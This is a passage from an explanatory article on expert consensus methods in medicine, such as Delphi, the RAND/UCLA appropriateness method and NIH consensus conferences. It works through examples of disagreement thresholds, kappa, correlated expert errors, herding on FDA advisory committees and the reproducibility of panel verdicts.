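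| Structured interaction | Yes, through the questionnaires | Yes, in four stages | Yes, scenario by scenario | Not in the panel's private discussion |
| How views are combined | Median or a set percentage | Sum of points or ratings | Median plus a test for disagreement | Discussion until the panel accepts a text |

The yes and no entries follow a comparison by Murphy and colleagues, which covers the usual forms of these methods, though individual studies often mix them. The RAND/UCLA method is itself a mixture, and specialists disagree on what to call it. Its developers called it a modified Delphi, while Murphy and colleagues classify it as a modified nominal group technique. Fitch and colleagues reject that label because panellists start from a fixed list of scenarios rather than their own ideas. They also doubt that it is a consensus method at all, since it aims to find out whether experts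 agree, not to bring them to agreement.

The more important difference is over whether the panel should meet. Delphi's inventors thought the dangers of a meeting outweighed its benefits, while Fitch and colleagues argue that a good moderator can largely control those dangers. Their confidence comes from running many such panels, but they were also defending their own method. Direct trials can test which approach gives better answers.

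### When does a RAND/UCLA panel disagree?

After the second round the researchers put each scenario into one of three classes:

- **Appropriate:** the median is 7 to 9 and there is no disagreement.
- **Uncertain:** the median is 4 to 6, or there is disagreement, whatever the median.
- **Inappropriate:** the median is 1 to 3 and there is no disagreement.

By the standard definition, a panel of nine disagrees when at least three panellists rate the scenario 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

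If the nine ratings are 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, the median (the fifth rating) is 7. Seven ratings are in the top third of the scale and only one is in the bottom third, so there is no disagreement, and the procedure counts as appropriate for this type of patient.

If the ratings are instead 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the median is again 7, but three ratings are in the bottom third of the scale and five are in the top third. The panel disagrees, so the scenario counts as uncertain. If only the median counted, the panel would have recommended a procedure that a third of its members thought did more harm than good.

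A one-point change in a single rating can change the result. If the panellist who gave a 3 in the second example had given a 4, only two ratings would have been in the bottom third, and the procedure would have been classed as appropriate. "Uncertain" also covers two different situations. The nine panellists may all choose 5, agreeing that the case is finely balanced or that they can't tell, or they may be split between 2s and 8s, with each side sure of its view. A new trial might help in both situations, but only in the second is there a disagreement to explain.

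Panels of other sizes need different cut-offs for disagreement. European researchers required three ratings at each end of the scale for panels of 8 to 10, four for 11 to 13, and five for 14 to 16. Three people are 38 per cent of a panel of eight but only 30 per cent of a panel of ten, so disagreement is less likely to be recorded in the smaller panel. With an even number of panellists, the median can fall at 6.5. Most researchers count this as appropriate, which Fitch and colleagues point out favours doctors' freedom to operate.

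Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid designed a measure for panels of any size. They take the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, which is roughly the spread of the middle 40 per cent. The panel disagrees if this range is larger than a limit that depends on how far the ratings lean to one side:

limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the range's midpoint from 5)

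In the second example above, the percentiles are 3.8 and 7.6, so the range is 3.8 and its midpoint is 5.7. The limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 3.4. The range is larger than the limit, so the scenario is uncertain under this measure too.

The two definitions usually agree because the Madrid group chose the constants to reproduce the older rule. In one case from the manual where they differ, eight of twelve panellists rate a scenario from 1 to 3, and the other four rate it 7 or 8. Under the older rule, four ratings at each end mean disagreement, so the scenario is classed as uncertain. Under the Madrid measure, the range is 3.5 and the limit 3.78, so there is no disagreement and the procedure is classed as inappropriate. Fitch and colleagues think the newer measure makes more sense here because two thirds of the panel are on one side. But a third of the panel still thinks the procedure clearly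 worthwhile, and statistics can't determine how large a minority has to be before it counts.

### How thresholds and outliers change the result

Delphi has no standard rule of this kind, so each team has to define consensus for itself. Suppose 20 panellists rate three statements from 1 to 9:

| Statement | Ratings of 7–9 | Ratings of 4–6 | Ratings of 1–3 | At least 80% rate it 7–9 | At least 70% rate it 7–9 | Median of at least 7 |
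|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 0 | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| B | 15 | 3 | 2 | No | Consensus | Consensus |
| C | 12 | 1 | 7 | No | No | Consensus |

The same answers yield one, two or three agreed statements, depending on the rule. Some teams also test for disagreement alongside the median, and treat a statement as disputed if at least a third of the panel rates it at the opposite end of the scale. This would remove C, which 35 per cent of the panel rated 1 to 3. All of these rules are defensible, so a team that chooses one after seeing the answers can pick whichever gives the list it wanted. McMillan and colleagues therefore insist that researchers choose a rule before they start.

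The effect is just as large in real data. Murphy and colleagues report a 1990 study by Naylor and colleagues, in which 16 panellists rated how long patients in 438 scenarios could safely wait for a heart procedure. They never all chose the same point on the nine-point scale. At least three quarters chose the same point in 1.4 per cent of scenarios, and a simple majority did so in 23 per cent. When the researchers merged the nine points into three categories (treat, wait or do not treat), three quarters of the panel agreed in 59 per cent of scenarios.

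Part of that increase comes from chance, because people who answer at random will coincide more often when there are fewer categories. Kappa corrects for this. It is a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two randomly chosen members of this panel picked the same category 65 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43, which implies that they would have agreed about 39 per cent of the time by chance alone. They picked the same scale point 29 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.16.

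Researchers can also produce agreement by dropping outliers, the ratings furthest from the rest. The usual justification is that one careless or eccentric panellist should not decide the result. The earlier ratings of 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 counted as uncertain. Without the highest and the lowest, the median is still 7, but only two ratings are in the bottom third of the scale. If the researchers still require three ratings at each end for disagreement, the procedure is now classed as appropriate. Some researchers instead drop the two ratings furthest from the median, which here are the 1 and the 2, both from panellists who rated the procedure inappropriate.

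Murphy and colleagues compared how often several panels agreed when the same ratings were analysed with and without the most extreme ones. In a panel on endoscopy, in which doctors examine the gut with a camera on a flexible tube, all nine ratings were in the same third of the scale for 25 per cent of scenarios. Without the highest and lowest ratings, this rose to 41 per cent. In a Japanese panel on hip replacement, all ratings were within three neighbouring points for 32 per cent of scenarios. This rose to 55 per cent without the highest and lowest ratings, and to 69 per cent without the two furthest from the median.

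Outliers can also drop out of a Delphi study. Shang reports dropout rates from 0 to 92 per cent and warns that people who disagree with the majority may be the ones who leave. If five of the seven panellists who rated statement C from 1 to 3 did not answer the second questionnaire, and everyone else kept their ratings, 12 of the remaining 15 (80 per cent) would support it, enough to pass the strictest of the three rules.

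A stricter threshold isn't always better, though. Murphy and colleagues point out that as researchers demand more agreement, the statements that pass become blander, until only those nobody would dispute are left.

### Why converging answers need not be more accurate

Answers nearly always move closer together between rounds, but this does not necessarily mean they become more accurate. The seven experts' estimates on atomic bombs differed by a factor of a hundred at first and by a factor of about two at the end, but nobody could check whether the true number was anywhere near the final range of 167 to 360.

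Suppose the true value is 100 and five experts answer 40, 50, 60, 70 and 120. The organisers report the median, 60, and in the next round the experts answer 55, 58, 60, 62 and 75. The range has shrunk from 80 to 20, but the median is still 40 too low, and the range no longer includes the true value. If the expert who said 120 knew something the others didn't, the group has also lost most of that information.

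Feedback of a median tells people what the others think but gives them no new facts about the question. The group becomes more accurate if those who know least change their answers most, but less accurate if the well-informed give way. Random errors tend to cancel out when the organisers combine many answers, but a shared bias remains however many rounds they run. The early procedure may have encouraged people to give way, because only those whose answers fell outside the middle half had to defend them, and they could avoid this by moving inwards.

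Dalkey tested this in 1968, mostly on UCLA students. He asked them questions with known answers that they would have to estimate, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the median and the middle half of the answers, and then answered again. The group's median moved closer to the truth on eight questions, moved further away on four, and was equally accurate on the other eight. Over 287 questions across all the experiments, the second-round medians were somewhat better than the first, but the improvement was small compared with how much the answers converged. Individual scores improved much more, mainly because people with extreme first answers moved towards the middle.

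So feedback helped a little on average, at least with students and almanac questions. But close agreement was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The correlation between the spread of the answers to a question and the error of the group's median was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The errors were also larger than random scatter would explain, so the students shared some misconceptions.

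RAND, which invented Delphi, later published a critique of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi against the standards for designing tests and experiments and called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. More than 20 years later, Murphy and colleagues reviewed the research and found clear evidence that two or more rounds bring some convergence in both Delphi and the nominal group technique, but they could not tell whether the group's decisions became more accurate.

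## When is agreement among experts a reason to believe them?

Panellists may agree because each has found good evidence for the same answer, because they trained under the same professors, or because nobody wanted to contradict the chair. Answers in a Delphi study converge in all three cases, so an outsider has to judge how likely the panel would have been to agree if the answer were wrong.

*When is consensus knowledge based?*, by Boaz Miller, examines a test that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 2001. Under this test, a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert gets such claims right 80 per cent of the time. Her endorsement raises the odds that it is true to 4 to 1. If a colleague with the same record reaches the same verdict from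 separate evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If he only repeats what she said, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many others repeat it too. Goldman's own example of such repetition is a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them.

### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

The same point applies to estimates of a quantity, such as the percentage of patients who die after an operation. Suppose each of n experts is wrong by a random amount with standard deviation s, which is roughly the size of a typical error. The correlation r between any two experts' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then:

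variance of the average = s² × [(1 − r)/n + r]

The variance of the experts' total is the sum of n individual variances of s² and n(n − 1) shared terms of r × s². Dividing this sum by n² gives the formula for the variance of the average, and the square root of that variance is the average's typical error.

With 12 experts, s = 10 percentage points and r = 0, the variance is 100/12 = 8.3, so the average is typically off by about 2.9 points. With r = 0.5, the variance is 100 × (0.5/12 + 0.5) = 54.2, and the typical error is 7.4 points. Two independent experts would do slightly better, with a typical error of 7.1 points. Recruiting more experts of the same kind hardly helps, because only the first part of the formula shrinks as n grows. The average of a thousand such experts would still typically be off by 7.1 points.

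| Correlation between errors | Typical spread of the 12 answers | Typical error of their average | Number of independent experts with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 1.2 |

As the correlation between the experts' errors rises, their answers lie closer together and the average becomes less accurate. So a panel whose members share a mistake can look more precise than one whose members don't, and nobody can tell the two apart from the answers alone. The formula also assumes that the answers centre on the truth. If the published studies exaggerate a treatment's benefit, that bias adds to the error the formula gives.

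If 12 people judge independently and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, all 12 will be right only 7 per cent of the time, and at least one will nearly always dissent. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance, they would be unanimous only about 89 per cent of the time. Since NIH panels hardly ever recorded dissent, either their questions were very easy or the members' final judgements were far from independent.

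### What discussion adds and what it loses

Panels are supposed to give up some independence so that members can share what they know. A biostatistician may notice that a trial left out the patients who did worst, and a surgeon may know that the operation has changed since the trial. Miller objects to Goldman's test partly for this reason. People who argue with each other and divide up the work become less independent, but we have good reason to trust their conclusion more than that of someone working alone.

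By the formula, if 12 independent experts talk until their errors have a correlation of 0.5, discussion has to cut each person's typical error from 10 to below 3.9 to make their average more accurate than it was before. That is a large reduction. But experts who have read the same journals start out with correlated errors, so they have less independence to lose.

Groups can fail to share the information that makes discussion worthwhile. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. One candidate was better than the others on the full list of facts. When every member had the full list, about two thirds of the students preferred this candidate before the discussion, and 83 per cent of the groups chose him after it. Other groups had the same facts between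 them, but each favourable fact about the best candidate went to only one member, while every member saw the unfavourable ones. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose him, although they could have worked out that he was the best by pooling what they knew.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. If anyone who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all 12 panellists know is almost certain to come up, while a fact that only one of them knows has a 30 per cent chance. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, reviews the social reasons. Repeating what everybody knows makes the speaker and the listeners look competent to one another. An unfamiliar fact takes effort to explain, and people hesitate to raise one in front of colleagues they regard as more expert, so high-status panellists can silence others without meaning to.

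The students' task was designed so that the shared facts misled them, and nobody knows how often real panels are in that position. But the NIH format created the conditions for this by splitting a mixed panel into subcommittees, so on most points a few members knew much more than the rest.

Discussion can also push a group towards an extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman put more than 3,000 citizens on about 500 mock juries of six. Jurors first wrote down privately how severely they would punish a company, then discussed the case and agreed on a verdict. Juries whose members leaned towards severity became more severe, and lenient ones more lenient. In 27 per cent of juries, the money award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written down beforehand. One explanation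 is that a group that leans one way hears mostly arguments for that side. Jurors setting a penalty have no correct figure to find, so experts assessing clinical trials may polarise less. But a panel that starts out mildly in favour of an operation could still endorse it more firmly than its members would have alone.

Studies that directly compare panel methods, discussed later, test whether structured procedures avoid these faults. Most of the evidence on real committees comes from a single rule change.

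### What happened when FDA committees stopped voting in turn?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on its harder decisions about drugs and medical devices. Until August 2007, members voted aloud one after another and gave their reasons as they went. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the doctor who had to go first told the chair, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Members now vote at the same time by pressing buttons, and explain their votes afterwards.

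The FDA was worried about herding, in which people follow earlier votes instead of their own judgement. Herding can be rational. Suppose every member is right 80 per cent of the time, and one who leans towards "no" has just heard two colleagues vote "yes". If they judged independently, their votes give odds of 16 to 1 in favour. Her own opinion gives odds of 4 to 1 against, so the combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour and she votes "yes". Everybody after her can reason the same way, so a unanimous vote of eleven may contain only two independent judgements. The first two voters will both be wrong 4 per cent of the time, and the whole committee will then be wrong too. A majority of eleven independent voters would be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

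Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated the extent of herding from 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when members voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted simultaneously. But members may vote alike because they have all seen the same convincing trial. So Newham and Midjord built a statistical model in which each member receives a private signal about the drug and some members also take account of earlier votes. The simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they can't see each other's choices. The order of "yes" and "no" in the older, sequential votes helps to show how far members followed those before them.

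They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, in which the member would have voted the other way without hearing the others. The second figure is much lower because a member's own view usually agrees with the earlier votes or is strong enough to outweigh them. Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55 against 38 per cent), and patient representatives seemed the least open, at 32 per cent, though that estimate is imprecise. In simulations using these estimates, herd voting raised the share of unanimous votes from 9 to 25 per cent on evenly balanced questions, and from 28.5 to 43 per cent on questions where approval looked likely from the start.

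People outside a panel treat its unanimity as a strong signal. Chan and Markou report that the FDA follows 97 per cent of its committees' unanimous recommendations, compared with 82 per cent of those that only a majority supports.

However, the herding estimate depends on the model, because nobody observed how members would have voted under the other rule. The model also leaves out the hours of discussion before the vote, which is a serious gap because Chan and Markou found that the discussions changed too. They analysed transcripts of 563 meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016. After the switch, members shared the speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to each other (9.9 per cent of all questions, up from 8.0). The discussions also covered a wider range of subjects, which Chan and Markou measured by how widely the words used in a meeting varied in meaning. They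 estimate that the broader discussions account for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. Their explanation is that members who can't hear the others vote first have to find out beforehand what they know. If that is right, some of the agreement that looks like herding was due to narrower discussions before the switch.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers split votes from 1997 to 2005 on one FDA panel, for heart and circulation devices. Members whose seats meant that they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. This doesn't fit the simplest account of herding, in which later speakers join the majority. Perhaps the early speakers won over enough colleagues during the discussion to form the majority, though one panel's split votes can't settle this. If they did, a secret vote at the end would come too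 late to undo their influence.

It is unclear whether simultaneous voting improved the committees' advice. Companies or the FDA later withdrew 6 of the 70 FDA-approved drugs (8.6 per cent) that committees had recommended when members voted in turn, and 5 of the 145 (3.4 per cent) that they had recommended after the change. The committees hadn't become stricter, since they recommended 67 per cent of drugs before the change and 72 per cent after it. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan describes simultaneous decisions as "more than twice as effective", but eleven withdrawals are too few to support this. The difference could easily be chance, and the newer drugs had been on the market for less time. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the difference was not statistically significant.

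The stronger result concerns drugs that entered the market without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label. The FDA later added one to 14 of 43 such drugs from the earlier period and to 6 of 68 from the later one, and the difference remained after the same adjustment. But every committee changed its rule on the same day, so none kept the old rule for comparison. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest around that time, and in September 2007 Congress gave it new powers over drug safety and labelling. The switch cost almost nothing and probably improved the discussions, but it is much less certain that it made the drugs safer.

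Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, studied the value of discussion at FDA committee meetings from 2007 to 2020. In their model, members learn together from the answers company and FDA staff give to their questions, and decide when to stop asking. They estimate that halving or eliminating the time for questions would generally make the advice much less accurate. They put the chance of correct advice above 80 per cent for seven of 15 committees and below 50 per cent for four. Those four had adequate information, but cared so much more about one kind of error than the other that they did very well at approving good drugs, for example, but badly at rejecting bad ones.

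"Correct" here means correct according to the model, not according to what later happened to patients. Newham and Midjord's model assumes that members have private information but no discussion, while Canen and Iaryczower's assumes a public discussion but no private information. Real panels have both. The results are compatible with a rule that Chan and Markou also recommend, that members should share their information before the vote but keep their verdicts to themselves until everyone has voted. Members of NIH panels shared their information but did not keep their verdicts to themselves in this way, because the panels had no vote.

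### Did NIH panels settle anything?

The philosopher Miriam Solomon thinks the quality of a panel's discussion often made little difference, because most NIH conferences took place after researchers had already settled the question. Her 2015 book *Making Medical Knowledge* (reviewed in Fins 2016) calls the conferences "epistemic rituals" that officially endorsed results the experts had accepted and passed them on to doctors. If she is right, a panel's agreement is evidence that the specialists agreed, but adds little evidence that they were right.

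Her best-known example is the 1994 conference on *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers. By then the main trials had shown that antibiotics worked, and leading clinicians were already convinced. She also cites John Ferguson, the programme's long-time director, who wrote in 1993 that organisers often knew the likely outcome and used the conference to inform the profession. She asks what is left for a panel to decide once it has a systematic review. Physicists who disagree look for more data, and she sees no reason why a group of doctors at a conference should be able to resolve a dispute that the data have not resolved.

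The NIH later required very good evidence for a consensus conference, which supports her claim about timing. Her account fits some of the earlier conferences less well, such as the one on liver transplantation, which NIH staff had recently considered experimental.

Two other philosophers, Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel, reply that experts may still disagree about what follows from good studies. They distinguish an academic consensus among specialists from an interface consensus, which gives other people a chance to contest the specialists' view. In their reading, the 1994 panel went beyond the case for antibiotics by restricting the treatment to infected patients who had ulcers, warning that wider use could breed resistant bacteria, and listing groups, such as children, whom researchers had hardly studied. Their other example is the 2002 conference on hepatitis C, where the panel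 concluded that a newer form of the drug interferon, combined with ribavirin, worked better than the older combination. The FDA had not said this in its announcements the year before.

*Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public*, a French article on this dispute, takes a position between the two. The panels added no scientific finding missing from the literature, but the public session let people challenge the draft. The author watched a recording of the 2002 session, in which members of an audience of about 300 made more than 50 comments. They objected that some figures were too low or too old, pointed out missing studies and patient groups, and questioned the wording. The panel took up some of their points in the final statement.

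The democratic argument for public participation is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The epistemic argument is that patients may know things researchers overlook, such as what it is like to live with a side effect. The 2002 session is good evidence for letting outsiders criticise a draft, but weak evidence for the epistemic value of lay participation. Most of the people who spoke were academics, some of whom had apparently given talks on the previous days. One patient representative asked the panel to advise against drinking any alcohol until somebody had established a safe amount. Researchers queued at the microphones and time ran out, so lay people had little chance to show what they could contribute.

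Solomon seems right that many panels did more to spread conclusions than to reach them. Even so, a systematic review leaves work for a panel to do. A review can establish that a treatment worked in the trials, but somebody still has to decide whether the results apply to older or sicker patients, and how much weight to give to conflicting kinds of study. Miller points out that different accepted methods of combining evidence can produce different conclusions from the same studies. Panel members can disagree about these judgments without anyone having misread the data.

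### Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus

In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon calls expertise a valuable guide that people should not mistake for certainty, and argues that lay people can and should examine how experts came to agree. Miller offers a way to do this for people who can't check the conclusion themselves. He treats knowledge as one possible explanation of an agreement and asks whether it is the best one.

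Experts may agree for reasons other than knowing the answer. They may have been lucky, or may share a bias that they are unlikely to notice. They may also have chosen to present a united view despite disagreeing. Miller cites a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and that the public would not cope with uncertainty.

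The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that such explanations become implausible when a large, uncoerced and very mixed group agrees, since it would be a strange coincidence if many different biases led to the same conclusion. Solomon's earlier work on the history of science suggests that such coincidences are fairly common, and Miller sides with her, using the ulcer case again. For about thirty years before the bacterial theory won, most doctors blamed excess stomach acid, and several largely separate influences favoured this wrong answer. An influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists believed that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from acid-reducing drugs that patients took for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

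Tucker can reply that real consensus means no dissent at all, which biases would rarely produce. Miller answers that knowledge would rarely produce it either. If each of 100 scientists has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least 90 accept it, but only a 0.6 per cent chance that all 100 do. Consensus therefore has to mean very wide agreement, which biases can produce.

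He therefore sets three conditions, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Social calibration.** The members use the same standards of evidence and basic terms, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Miller's counterexample is the document of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, which delegates could all accept partly because terms such as "reproductive rights" stayed open to different readings.
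- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and the group has not ignored or suppressed evidence against it.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, with studies of several kinds in support. It would look convincing until one learned that tobacco companies had paid for all of them.

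An NIH panel would only partly meet these criteria. Its endorsement of gallbladder surgery by a "competent" surgeon raised the same problem as the Cairo case, because members could agree on the word without agreeing on which surgeons qualified. The later statements, which drew on systematic reviews, did better on consilience than the early ones. Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, likewise asks conferences that combine evidence to consider all of it and to reach some agreement about the hypothesis. These aims can conflict, because admitting more kinds of evidence gives a panel more to disagree about.

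Diversity was, in principle, one of the format's strengths. The formula for correlated errors shows why a diverse panel can be more accurate even if its members have less expertise. If 12 specialists are each typically off by 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is typically off by 7.4. If 12 people from different fields know less and are each typically off by 14, but their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, their average is typically off by 5.9. The diverse panel loses this advantage if its members know much less than that or all defer to the same speakers. How much the mix of specialties changed real verdicts has to be judged from separate evidence.

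Miller's conditions are hard to apply. He gives no threshold for any of them, and judging consilience, or whether the evidence really points one way, takes some of the expertise that lay readers lack. They can check diversity and funding more easily. Miller also wrote about whole research communities, not panels of a dozen people who have read the same review and listened to the same talks. If a consensus fails the conditions, he does not conclude that the claim is false, since the trials behind it may still be good, but the agreement gives no extra reason to believe it.

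## Would a second panel reach the same verdict?

Panellists who agree after hearing the same talks and arguing in the same room may only have persuaded one another. Giving the same question to a second panel is the most direct way to find out how much the verdict depends on who was there. If the two panels disagree, at most one is right, and a reader who has seen only one verdict can't tell whether it is the right one.

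Researchers have tested this several times with the RAND/UCLA method, whose verdicts are easy to compare because every panel can rate the same list of scenarios.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two panels rate the same 100 scenarios, and each judges an operation inappropriate in 30 of them. Both panels judge it inappropriate in 20 scenarios, and neither does in 60.

| | Panel B: inappropriate | Panel B: not inappropriate | Total |
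|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A: inappropriate | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Panel A: not inappropriate | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raw agreement is 80 per cent. But two panels that each picked 30 scenarios at random would agree fairly often too. Both would pick the same scenario 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time, and both would pass it over 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time, so chance alone gives 58 per cent. Kappa is the share of the remaining 42 points that the panels achieved:

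kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52

Researchers usually call a kappa of about 0.5 "moderate" and one above 0.6 "substantial". These labels are conventions, and whether a value is good enough depends on how people use the verdicts. If an insurer refused to pay for every operation that panel A thought inappropriate, panel B would object to the refusal in a third of the scenarios.

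Raw agreement is most misleading when one verdict is rare. If two panels each class five of 100 scenarios as inappropriate, but choose entirely different ones, they still agree on the other 90. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero, which fairly reflects the panels' failure to agree on any inappropriate operation.

### Three panels on the same two operations

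RAND and others had applied the method to more than 20 procedures before anyone rigorously tested its reliability, according to the project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) report the test in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. They chose hysterectomy (removal of the womb) and coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart through bypass surgery or by widening an artery with a balloon). Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew three panels of nine for each procedure by stratified random sampling, choosing at random within set groups so that each panel had a similar mix of members.

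The three panels for each procedure worked independently on the same scenarios. The researchers reduced the final ratings to yes-or-no verdicts, because overuse depends on whether an operation is inappropriate and underuse on whether it is necessary. They did not assess whether hysterectomies were necessary. The last column below is calculated from the agreement rates, since whenever three panels split on a yes-or-no verdict, exactly two of the three pairs disagree.

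| Verdict | Agreement in each pair of panels | Three-way kappa | All three panels agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation inappropriate | 95, 94 and 96% | 0.52 | about 92.5% of scenarios |
| Coronary revascularisation necessary | 93, 92 and 92% | 0.83 | about 88.5% |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 88, 70 and 74% | 0.51 | about 66% |

The coronary panels agreed slightly more often on whether an operation was inappropriate than on whether it was necessary, yet kappa is far lower for inappropriateness because the panels rarely gave that verdict. The kappa and raw agreement imply that they gave it in only about 5 or 6 per cent of scenarios on average. When one panel judged an operation inappropriate, another agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent when one judged it necessary.

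For hysterectomy, the kappa of 0.51 is an average that obscures how much one of the three panels differed from the other two. That panel stood alone on about 22 per cent of the scenarios, while the others did so on about 8 and 4 per cent. All three were drawn from the same list of nominees by the same random procedure, so a research team that convened only one panel could have drawn the unusual one without knowing it.

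Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the operations. The share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent, so it could about double, for example from 5 to 10 per cent, depending on which panel's criteria were used. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20 per cent, for example from 50 to 60 per cent of patients.

Two panels that agree on 95 per cent of scenarios can still differ by a factor of two on how many operations were inappropriate, which is the figure a newspaper or health ministry would quote. When few operations are judged inappropriate, a few disputed scenarios can double the total, especially if many patients fit them.

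Shekelle and colleagues called the method "far from perfect". They thought its criteria might be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients. This distinction makes sense because a strict panel will find more overuse in every hospital, so two panels may rank the hospitals in the same order even if their percentages differ. The ranking is less reliable if the hospitals treat different kinds of patients, because one panel may be strict about the elderly and another about people with mild symptoms. Differences between panels matter more for a single patient, whose result depends on one panel's view of one scenario.

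In the method's own manual, Fitch and colleagues call the reliability good for inappropriate coronary procedures, excellent for necessary ones, and "less than adequate" for hysterectomy, though comparable to that of other methods. But the kappas for overuse were almost identical, at 0.52 for the coronary procedures and 0.51 for hysterectomy. The lower rating for hysterectomy must therefore come from the raw agreement, which is high for the coronary procedures partly because inappropriate ones were rare.

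Fitch and colleagues also conjecture that panels are most reliable when they can extrapolate from solid evidence and judge by fairly objective outcomes. This is plausible, and it would mean that panels are less reliable when the evidence is weak, which is when people most need them. But two procedures are too few to test the conjecture, and Fitch and colleagues asked for further study.

Lawson, Gibbons and two colleagues, one of them Shekelle, reviewed the methodological research in 2012 and gave their conclusion as the title, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*. A method can be both "acceptable" and "far from perfect" if it is good enough for surveys of overuse but too unstable for decisions about one patient.

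### When the panels differ in membership or never meet

The 1998 study kept the mix of panellists and the procedure constant, so its figures reflect little more than chance differences in who was chosen. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) varied both. One panel consisted entirely of ophthalmologists (eye specialists), a second drew its doctors from several specialties and met in person, and a third was also mixed but worked by post. All three rated 2,894 scenarios. The researchers then matched the records of 1,020 patients to the scenarios and compared the results.

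| | Ophthalmologists | Mixed panel, in person | Mixed panel, by post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose surgery was appropriate | 92% | 92% | 70% |
| Patients whose surgery was uncertain | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| Patients whose surgery was inappropriate | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Scenarios classed as inappropriate | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.3% |

The weighted kappa for the scenarios was 0.53. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements, such as "appropriate" versus "uncertain", less heavily than large ones, such as "appropriate" versus "inappropriate".

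The two panels in the first row gave the same answer but had different standards. The mixed panel that met in person rated about 16 times as many scenarios inappropriate as the ophthalmologists did, but few patients in the sample fitted those scenarios. The study suggests that the close match may be due to the low rate of overuse among these patients. In a region where surgeons operated more freely, the two panels might have reported quite different rates.

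The reverse happened with the two mixed panels, which classed similar shares of scenarios as inappropriate but differed by 22 percentage points on the share of patients who had appropriate surgery. All 1,020 patients fitted just 259 of the 2,894 scenarios, or 9 per cent. Panels that agree over a long list of scenarios may therefore still judge real care differently, unless they also agree on the few scenarios that most patients fit.

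With one panel of each type, the study can't separate the effect of not meeting from the effect of having different members, so the third panel's doubts may not be due to working by post. A better comparison comes from Washington and colleagues, who added a fourth panel, working entirely by post, to three in-person panels on coronary revascularisation and hysterectomy, to see whether a cheaper process could keep guidelines up to date. Agreement between the two methods, measured by kappa, was 0.57 for inappropriate coronary procedures, 0.70 for inappropriate hysterectomies and 0.76 for necessary coronary procedures.

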